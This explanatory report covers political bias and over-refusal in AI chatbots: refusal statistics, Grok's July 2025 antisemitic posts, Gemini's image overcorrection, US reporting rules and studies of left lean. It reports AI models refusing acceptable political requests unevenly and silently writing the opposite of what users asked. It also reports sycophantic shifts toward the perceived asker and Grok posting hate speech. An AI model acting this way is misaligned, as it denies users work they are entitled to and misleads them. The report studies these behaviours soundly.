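Retraining takes time, so a developer may also add a filter or change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of every conversation. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm was a useful way of coping. The company added an instruction to the system prompt of its chatbot, claude.ai, that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user does so first. This partly solved the problem. A finding about election claims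 could lead to a similar instruction.

Standing instructions can also make a model refuse acceptable requests, a failure known as over-refusal. Without any instructions, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the acceptable ones. With the claude.ai instructions, it responded safely to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of acceptable ones. Anthropic made this trade-off on users' behalf, evidently judging it worthwhile, and most users would probably agree.

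Engineers make a similar choice when they decide how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless uses because it wants a wide safety margin. Developers can also change the threshold for particular users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk.

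When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block more acceptable requests than harmful ones. For example, a chatbot might receive 100,000 political requests, of which 1% break the company's policy. If its filter catches 95% of those 1,000 requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 99,000, it would make 950 correct blocks and 1,980 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked requests would be acceptable.

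Now divide the acceptable requests evenly between conservative and liberal viewpoints, and suppose that the filter makes more mistakes with the conservative ones:

| Viewpoint | Acceptable requests | Error rate | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 49,500 | 3% | 1,485 |
| Liberal | 49,500 | 1% | 495 |
| Total | 99,000 | 2% | 1,980 |

The overall error rate is still 2%, so a company that checked only the total would not notice that conservative requests receive three times as many wrong refusals. This can happen without anyone intending it. If most of the violations in the filter's training examples were about mail voting, the filter could learn to treat the subject itself as a sign of a violation.

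To find the gap, a tester has to sort the requests by viewpoint and compare the error rates, which is itself a test for bias. The tester also needs a reasonably large sample. With 100 requests from each side, the tester would expect three wrong refusals for one side and one for the other, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each side, the expected counts would be 30 and 10, which would be hard to dismiss.

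Some real models have shown a gap of this kind. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) attached biographies of simulated people to political questions and counted the refusals. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the time when the biography suggested a conservative and 16.2% when it suggested a liberal. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the rates were 13.5% and 3.1%. Haiku refused least often, 11.9% of the time, when the person had no obvious politics, so liberal biographies also raised its refusal rate. These results strongly support the critics' claim of unequal treatment. They do not establish that tests for bias or disinformation caused it, since many other parts of training affect when a model refuses.

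### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, an early benchmark for over-refusal, consisted largely of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench later applied the idea to a much larger set of prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used both in the usual way. The researchers gave a model only safe prompts, 962 from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, and had another model classify each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies classified as either kind of refusal.

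In developers' own tests, models have almost stopped refusing acceptable requests in ordinary chat. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly refused 0.08% of such requests, against 0.05% for Opus 4, a difference within the margin of error. Opus 4.1 also responded safely to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27%, so companies can make a model stricter without a measurable rise in wrong refusals. In September 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 300 acceptable requests about elections, and the model refused none.

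SpeechMap, by contrast, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully carried out only 35% of its requests for contentious speech, or 29% after the project changed the model that judges the answers. SpeechMap and Anthropic could both be right, because Anthropic measures refusals among requests it considers acceptable, while SpeechMap includes requests that many people would find offensive. If a company's policy treats a lawful opinion as hateful, the company will never count a refusal to write it as an over-refusal. A near-zero over-refusal rate is therefore a weak answer to conservatives who object to the policy.

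The outside figures also have problems. When SpeechMap tested possible replacements for its old judge, most agreed with the old one on slightly less than 80% of individual answers, and evasive answers were the hardest to classify. Total scores were much more stable. The choice of requests can also change the rankings. xAI's models have generally done well on SpeechMap, but Grok 4.3 refused 10% of the political requests in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), more than any of its rivals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Claude Opus 4.7 3% and GPT-5.5 1%.

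Over-refusal is also more common in some kinds of system than others. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that respond to audio and found an average over-refusal rate of 66.2% for Gemini 2.5. All the models refused less when they also received a written description of the background, which suggests that some had been refusing because they lacked context.

Counting refusals misses cases in which a model writes something different from what the user requested without flagging the change. The Future of Free Speech, a group that campaigns for free expression, reports that researchers at Princeton asked models for social media posts opposing a particular viewpoint. Some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. A user might notice a reversed post and try again, but a softened argument or an extra caveat is easier to miss.

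### Grok in July 2025

The best-known case of overcorrection is Google's Gemini image generator, which in 2024 drew historical figures with implausible racial diversity. Grok erred in the opposite direction. After Musk complained that it was "parroting legacy media", xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), xAI now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

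On July 8, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages on X. It praised Adolf Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The same day, xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

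Many observers blamed the new line about political incorrectness. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that the posts followed the change and that Grok's instructions had probably played a role. xAI was more specific in its apology, saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, The Post Millennial reported. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo existing X posts, including extremist ones, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

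The timing fits both explanations, and outsiders cannot rule out that the published and old instructions together caused the posts. But xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If that is right, a few sentences of instructions were enough to produce the posts without any retraining.

Later tests by The New York Times make that easier to believe. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different instructions xAI had used over time, and the answers changed with the instructions, according to The Decoder. For example, Grok had declined in May to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but it gave an answer under the July instructions.

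Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" and said that a real fix would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. The Decoder reported that xAI dropped the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3, but that a version of it soon appeared in Grok 4. The revised wording required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

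xAI had little reason to add its hate speech filter for the government's sake. Trump had revoked Biden's order six months earlier, and Musk was among the best-known opponents of "woke" guardrails. The company was embarrassed in public and acted within a day. That supports the view that AI companies would restrict some kinds of speech whatever officials asked of them, though praise for Hitler is an easy case and an argument against mail voting is not.

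### Tests that find too much refusal

Testing for bias and disinformation can narrow the range of lawful things a model will say, most easily when a company penalises bad answers but never counts wrong refusals. But testers can look for wrong refusals as deliberately as they look for slurs or false numbers.

The Oversight Board is the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content. For its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The method resembles the counterfactual tests that NIST suggests for race and sex, except that the researchers varied the government. Five of the places, including China and Saudi Arabia, actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five, including the United States and Japan, do not. The researchers sent their requests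 from Australia, so none of the restrictive laws applied to them.

The models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the widest gaps, at 16% and 59%. It wrote a flyer against Donald Trump all five times the researchers asked, but refused all five requests for one against Xi Jinping. It wrote in one reply that it could not make a flyer criticising Xi "or any other political leader". Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of the others, while Grok 4 Fast refused nothing in either group.

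The Board could not determine the cause. The models might have learned the pattern from their training data, or developers might have taught them to be careful about protests that could put people in danger. Either way, the models withheld political criticism that was lawful where the user was, and the test showed their developers a specific problem to fix.

Retraining can reduce refusals as well as create them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* trained a model to treat opposing political requests alike, and the model's refusals on the paper's test fell from 4% to zero. SpeechMap, an evaluation run outside xAI, found that the company's Grok 4 Fast was refusing more requests for contentious speech than earlier Grok models. After xAI responded, the share of requests that Grok 4 Fast carried out rose from 77.5% to 94.1% in its reasoning version, and from 77.9% to 97.9%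 in the version that answers directly.

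## Did the Biden administration pressure AI companies to censor their models?

Biden's officials asked AI companies to test for bias, and at least one company, Google, released a product that clearly overcorrected for it. The critics are right about censorship only if the officials' requests helped cause the overcorrection, and there is little public evidence that they did. The one binding demand on developers concerned weapons, hacking and similar dangers, and Google's error has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve the government. But the Commerce Department also proposed a reporting rule broad enough to cover bias, and evidence about companies' private dealings with officials could still change this conclusion.

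### The reporting duty

Section 4.2 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report red-team results and describe what they had done to meet "safety objectives", including any changes that improved those results. The order did not define those objectives. The reporting requirement supports the critics' case, because a company that must tell the government how it improved its results has a reason to improve them.

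The order's interim list of results to report, which applied until NIST wrote its guidance, left out bias and disinformation, unless the phrase about using software "to influence real or virtual events" covers propaganda. The list follows the same sequence as the voluntary commitments of July 2023, but it has this phrase where the commitments mention models connected to other systems and tools, and it stops just before the commitments' item on bias and discrimination. The phrase therefore most likely refers to models that operate other software or equipment, and the drafters probably left bias out on purpose.

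NIST released draft guidance from its AI Safety Institute in July 2024, six months before Trump revoked the order. The draft covered the deliberate misuse of powerful models, for instance to build weapons or attack computers. Steve DelBianco of NetChoice had feared that officials would use the reports to look for bias. Neither the interim list nor this draft included a check for bias, but he had some reason to worry, because the order's definition of red-teaming mentions "discriminatory outputs".

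The duty also applied to very few models. According to CIO Dive, a senior official told reporters in 2023 that, as the official understood it, the threshold would not cover any system then on the market. Most of the chatbots that conservatives complained about in early 2024 were therefore not covered. But the duty did apply to their makers if they were planning larger models, and a company might well adjust its current product to please an agency that would soon examine its next one.

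### A rule that stayed a proposal

The Commerce Department assigned its Bureau of Industry and Security to collect the reports. On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September, it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer questions from the bureau. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that the threshold for models still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

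This proposal is better evidence for the critics than the order itself. The bureau said its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, which included red-team results and "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models. The bureau attributed this catch-all topic to Biden's order, but section 4.2 of the order doesn't contain it. The bureau also left NIST's guidance out of the rule's wording on red-team results, and it kept the definition of red-teaming that includes discriminatory outputs. An official could therefore have asked how a model performed on tests for bias. The company would have had to answer or risk the civil and criminal penalties that Bullock (2024) notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*.

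The bureau justified the rule on national defence grounds. It wanted to know whether the armed forces could rely on the models, whether hackers could disable or steal them, and whether an enemy could use them to make weapons. It did not raise bias or disinformation as a concern, or indicate that it planned to ask about them.

The companies did not seem to expect an attack on their speech. Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, read the public comments and found no leading developer that objected to compulsory reporting as such. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer. OpenAI asked the bureau to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, so it had evidently noticed how much the bureau could ask. Fear could also explain the lack of objections, but these companies had already promised to share similar information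 voluntarily.

Bullock expected the bureau to adopt some version of the rule soon, but it apparently never did. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal the department has not finalised, and the order behind it lapsed in January 2025. In practice, companies faced the survey and the prospect of a rule.

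### Gemini's Vikings

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to make images of people. Users soon shared its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complained that it seemed to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Elon Musk was among the critics who called the company "woke". Google had paused the feature by February 22 (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

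Gemini used a separate model, Imagen 2, to generate images. Users who asked the chatbot how it worked reported that it rewrote their requests before passing them on, adding words for different ethnicities and sexes. A request for a Viking could then reach Imagen 2 as a request for a Black Viking. Such a rule is easy to add because it needs no retraining, but it will make historical pictures inaccurate unless someone writes an exception for them.

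Google's account was less specific. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw its search and advertising businesses, wrote that the company had "tuned" the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted it to work for users around the world. He argued that someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce exactly that.

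Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed two failures. Google had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, which accounts for the Vikings. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive, which could account for the missing white people. He denied that Google had intended Gemini to refuse to show any particular group and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

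Raghavan did not mention the government, but this is weak evidence against pressure, since a company that feared officials would be unlikely to accuse them in a blog post. His commercial explanation is still plausible, because Google sells to the whole world and had already been humiliated over race in 2015, when its photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas.

### The House staff's evidence

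The House Judiciary Committee's staff offered a different explanation for the images in *Censorship's Next Frontier*. They drew on a Google employee's testimony about external testing, but wrote only that the Biden administration's engagement with AI companies "may have" caused the outputs.

The testimony fits the public record, since Google's 2023 commitments included outside testing and attention to bias. But to connect the testing with Gemini's images of Vikings, the staff would have to show that testers had complained about too many white faces, that Google tuned Gemini in response, and that it would not have done so without the White House.

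Some of the federal documents came too late to have had much influence on the feature's design. NIST published AI 600-1, with its chief executive example, five months after Google paused the feature, and the Commerce Department sent its survey about a week before the launch. That leaves NIST's original framework, the 2023 commitments and Biden's order. In the order, Biden insisted that AI policy advance equity, but he was instructing federal agencies, and his examples were hiring, housing and health care.

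OpenAI had also done something similar before any of these documents existed. In July 2022 it announced that its image generator, DALL-E 2, would show a more diverse range of people when a request did not specify race or sex. That was six months before NIST published its framework and a year before the White House commitments. Google may have had other motives, but the critics cannot infer federal pressure from the technique alone.

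A weaker version of the House staff's claim is plausible. The White House had singled out bias and discrimination as problems companies should look for, but had not asked them to look for overcorrection. A Google manager could reasonably have concluded that a picture with too few minorities would cause more trouble in Washington than one with too many. Federal attention would then have been one influence on a decision Google might have made anyway, which is well short of coercion.

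### The AI Safety Institute's agreements

The government gained a more direct way to influence models on August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would work with the companies to measure capabilities and risks, and would suggest safety improvements. Officials could therefore comment on a model before the public saw it, which is close to what the critics feared.

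NIST did not mention bias or disinformation in the announcement, but it said the work would span "a range of risk areas" and build on Biden's order and the voluntary commitments, which leaves some room for both subjects. The tests the institute published were narrower. The institute and its British counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tried to get around Claude's safeguards. They did not measure the models' political opinions or willingness to argue for conservative positions.

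The agreements came six months after the Gemini episode, so they could not have caused it. Democrats are also no longer alone in wanting officials to examine advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 executive order aims to expand voluntary national security oversight of such models, and some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

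### Two investigations in 2025

In March 2025, Jim Jordan sought stronger evidence by asking sixteen companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, for all their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists all sixteen, which are the same companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. Musk's xAI, which never signed, did not get a letter. Jordan asked the right companies for the right records, but his requests alone don't prove that the administration pressured them.

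The committee has also investigated foreign governments. In March 2026 Jordan wrote to ten technology companies, this time including xAI, to remind them that the committee's subpoenas covered their communications with "foreign censors" such as the European Commission. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) says that companies have handed over thousands of internal documents and communications with the Commission. If those show that European officials changed the output of American products, they will partly weaken the case against Biden, since some changes that seemed to be responses to Washington may have been responses to Brussels.

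In July 2025, Missouri's then attorney general, Andrew Bailey, began a separate inquiry. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to ask whether they had trained their chatbots to distort historical facts while advertising the chatbots as neutral, according to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. As evidence, he cited chatbots that had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst" on antisemitism. JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reported that the chatbots cited the word "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Bailey thought they should have considered the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and Arab states that Trump's first administration brokered.

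Jordan wanted to know whether officials had made companies restrict their models. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that Bailey, himself an official, was complaining that companies had not restricted their models enough. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for The Future of Free Speech, accused him of jawboning, the practice he had sued the Biden administration over. Bailey could answer that he was policing false advertising, but the easiest way for a company to satisfy him was to change what its chatbot said about Trump.

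Bailey asked the companies how they had trained their models, not what federal officials had requested, so his letters are not evidence about Biden. They are, however, an example of direct pressure on AI companies. Bailey named four companies, objected to a particular answer and threatened them with a legal claim. Biden did none of these things in his published guidance on AI.

### Other reasons to restrict a model

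Concern for reputation is the best-supported rival explanation, since it is the most likely reason that Microsoft withdrew Tay and xAI filtered Grok's posts. But market pressure does not always lead to changes that conservatives dislike. Google paused Gemini's image generation within weeks because people were mocking it as woke.

The views of Google's staff could explain why the company prepared for complaints that its image generator left out minorities but missed the other kind of complaint. Engineers who had worried about such omissions for years might never have thought to ask for a German soldier from 1943. Nobody outside Google can say how much this mattered. Staff views are also hard to separate from government pressure, because an employee who already wants a change can use a White House commitment to persuade colleagues.

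Advertisers had great influence over social media companies, which placed advertisements beside users' posts. Chatbots carried little advertising in early 2024, so advertisers had less influence over AI companies, though Google earned most of its money from advertising elsewhere and had a brand to protect. Foreign law is a reasonable explanation for caution about hate speech or elections, particularly when a company sells one model in many countries, but it explains very little about why Google's Gemini generated images of Black Vikings.

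The change of president is a rough test of the government's influence. If companies had restricted their models mainly to please Biden's officials, they should have begun to stop after January 2025, when the reporting duty ended and the new administration turned against this kind of testing. Yet OpenAI still checks its models for hateful content, and in September 2026 Anthropic was still testing how Claude handles requests about elections. Companies might be keeping up a habit that officials helped to start, or they might expect the Democrats to return. But most of the companies that signed the 2023 commitments were already running red-team exercises, so Biden's requests seem neither to have started the practice nor to be needed to sustain it. The requests more likely reinforced a practice that companies already had reason to follow because of their reputations and their staff's opinions.

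### Records that could settle the question

The most useful records on Gemini are Google's own: the first proposal to diversify its images, the outside testers' reports, and the messages in which managers approved the final tuning. If the proposal predates the White House commitments of July 2023, or cites only complaints from users, the commitments did not cause it. A note in which a manager wrote that Google needed the change to satisfy the White House would support the House staff's claim. The support would be stronger if an official had complained about the images or hinted at consequences.

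The government has its own side of the correspondence with AI companies. The Commerce Department holds the questions from its January 2024 survey, and NIST holds whatever feedback the AI Safety Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI. The Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to publish companies' survey answers, but the department wrote the questions itself, and they would show whether it ever asked about bias. Since January 2025, both agencies have answered to a president who shares the critics' suspicions.

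## Do AI models lean against conservatives, and does safety training cause it?

Most AI models lean left when users ask about American politics without revealing their own views. Both Democrats and Republicans notice this. The size of the lean depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and on some tasks it shrinks or reverses. The critics' claim that safety training causes the lean is less certain. Post-training can change a model's politics, but the text models learn from also leans left, and researchers do not seem to have separated the effect of tests for bias and disinformation from that of the rest of post-training.

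### Questionnaires

The oldest way to test a chatbot's politics is to give it a political quiz written for people. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT 15 of these quizzes soon after its release in late 2022, and it scored on the left in 14. Later studies covered many more models. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed commercial models were more culturally progressive than models with downloadable weights. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that 25 of the 26 models tested in that study landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular quiz.

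Quizzes are easy to run and repeat, but they make a model choose between fixed answers, which few users ask it to do. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models' answers changed with the wording of the question and when the models could reply in their own words. Quizzes may also be poor predictors of how models make practical decisions. Timoneda describes a 2026 study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

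Models also adjust their answers to the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of their questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, so they could compare the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, each model was closer to the Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When they added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

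The conservative sentence probably had the larger effect because the answers had more room to move in that direction. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models take an unidentified asker for a researcher who expects liberal answers. When they had the models guess which answer the asker wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that this guess may not reflect what drives a model's answers. A conservative who asks a question without mentioning a party still gets the left-leaning default.

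### Ratings by voters

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people judge the models' written answers instead. In 2025 they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments in head-to-head comparisons. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The perceived lean varied by subject, and raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

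This is good evidence that the complaint is more than conservative grievance. But the study measured perceived slant, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who rejects the facts. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because most of their questions were about values and Democrats saw the slant too. They also found that telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans, so developers could reduce the perceived slant without retraining.

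### Paired requests

Testers can apply the counterfactual test to politics by making paired requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Neither essay has to be neutral, so the method suits tasks where the user wants an argument for one side.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs, which covered 150 topics and included requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair had similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

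Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet, to grade its own products, which is a conflict of interest. But when GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Sonnet on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85%. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their standing instructions and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. A low score also doesn't show which side a model favoured, so Llama's 66% could in principle come from treating liberals worse.

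*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, covers newer models and applies a stricter standard. The researchers paired subjects, such as Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights, and asked each model to praise and criticise both. One judge looked for differences in rhetoric, such as caveats attached to only one side. Another scored how directly the model helped. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but refused to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering narrower criticisms instead.

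| Model | Consistency of rhetoric | Helpfulness across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

These scores do not mean that models became far more biased after Anthropic's test. Anthropic notes that the more features a tester compares, the fewer models will count as even-handed. Pairing subjects also assumes that both deserve the same treatment, which is debatable for two presidents with different records. These scores, too, measure how unequal the treatment was, not whom it favoured.

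*Clash of Languages* (2026) looked for a political lean in 11 models. When a pair of answers was unbalanced, the one arguing for a proposition was better 11.5 times as often as the one arguing against it. The models also refused to argue against a proposition 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for it, though three models accounted for most of this gap. Which party benefits depends on how the tester words the proposition, so a set of liberal propositions could make a model look more left-wing than it is. Changing the language of the request moved the models' neutral point more than three times as far as changing the model did.

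OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varied the user's tone across about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One question asked about "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart complained that "our country is being invaded". Another model then scored the answers for bias from 0 to 1, with higher scores for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, volunteering opinions, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than its predecessors'.

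Charged liberal questions produced the most bias, while Törnberg and Schimmel found that conservative users moved the answers further. Both can be true, because a model that starts left of centre and moves towards every user will end up further from the centre with a liberal, even if it moves a greater distance for a conservative.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, that rate could be as high as 1%. That would still be low, though OpenAI defined bias itself and used its own model as the grader.

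### Refusals

Refusals are easier to count than slanted wording, but they can be harder to interpret. As described earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused political questions more often when the user's biography suggested a conservative. Timoneda found almost the reverse with a different method. He ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked for the system's position on an issue and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Google's Gemma refused everyone, GPT agreed with whoever was asking, and Grok accommodated only conservatives.

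Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it takes no position, even when it discusses the subject at length. Claude was therefore more willing to state a position to conservatives, but its positions did not move towards theirs. Some conservatives might have preferred a balanced summary. Refusal counts can establish unequal treatment, but judging which group was treated better requires reading the answers.

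The best-known refusal test is also one of the smallest. On February 6, 2024, Greg Lukianoff, president of the free speech group FIRE, told the House subcommittee on "weaponization" that his staff had asked ChatGPT for a poem about why each member was the best politician in the country. ChatGPT refused for two Republicans, Jim Jordan and Dan Bishop, and wrote only generic poems for two more, Matt Gaetz and Harriet Hageman. It wrote a poem for every Democrat. The transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), also shows that Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat, responded by submitting a ChatGPT poem praising Jordan, and later submitted others praising Bishop, Gaetz, Hageman and seven more Republicans. Techdirt's *Congressional Witness Claims ChatGPT Won’t Write Poems Praising Jim Jordan* also reports getting a poem from the same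 request.

The poems don't prove that Lukianoff was wrong, because ChatGPT can answer the same request differently each time. He acknowledged this but insisted that the inconsistency always favoured one side. His numbers are too small to support that claim. The subcommittee had 12 Republicans and nine Democrats. If ChatGPT had refused two members at random, both would have been Republicans about 31% of the time. If the generic poems also count as failures, there were four, and all four would have been for Republicans about 8% of the time by chance alone. He could have made the test much stronger by repeating each request 50 times and comparing members who were about equally famous and controversial.

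### Slant in the training text

A model may lean left because its training text does. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three models with public training data. They used other language models to classify about a million documents from the first stage of training. Most had no political leaning, but there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The models' positions on eight policy issues also correlated with those in their training data, at 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers did not alter the data and retrain the models, so they cannot say that the documents caused the positions.

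One of the models, OLMo 3, also has public post-training data. Its base model, the version before post-training, already leaned in the same direction as the finished one, which is evidence against the idea that safety training created the slant. But post-training may have strengthened it. The post-training data contained little political material, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one in the sample answers and by about 4.5 to one in the comparisons between better and worse answers.

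### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its finished version should show what post-training adds. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that base models tended to start further right and move left with further training, according to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). But base models are poor at answering questions, which makes the comparison difficult. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), Haller, Vamvas and colleagues got more stable results by first showing the models examples of real people's survey answers. They found that training a model to follow instructions can change the direction of its bias.

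*The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base and finished versions of one model and concludes that post-training makes its answers look neutral but leaves a partisan structure intact inside the model. The studies used different models, and companies do not all post-train in the same way, so post-training may not have a single effect.

Striking evidence that post-training can create a political preference comes from a test about countries rather than American parties. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short accounts of international disputes and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the post-trained version favoured China by odds of roughly 18 to one. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction one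 would expect given its developer's home region. The base models may have had preferences that the test did not reveal, but a change as large as Qwen's is hard to attribute entirely to the pretraining data.

### Human ratings and the pull of truth

Human raters are one likely source of such changes. Developers often use the raters' judgements to train a reward model, a program that learns to score answers as the raters would and then guides the chatbot's training. Fulay and colleagues gave three public reward models 13,855 pairs of statements, with each pair giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The preference could have come from the raters' own politics, or from the tone they rewarded on unrelated subjects.

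The researchers then tried to remove the raters' opinions by training new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts, after removing the few political examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of data and model size, the new models still favoured left-leaning statements. Patterns of wording might explain this for the everyday facts, but not for the other three sets.

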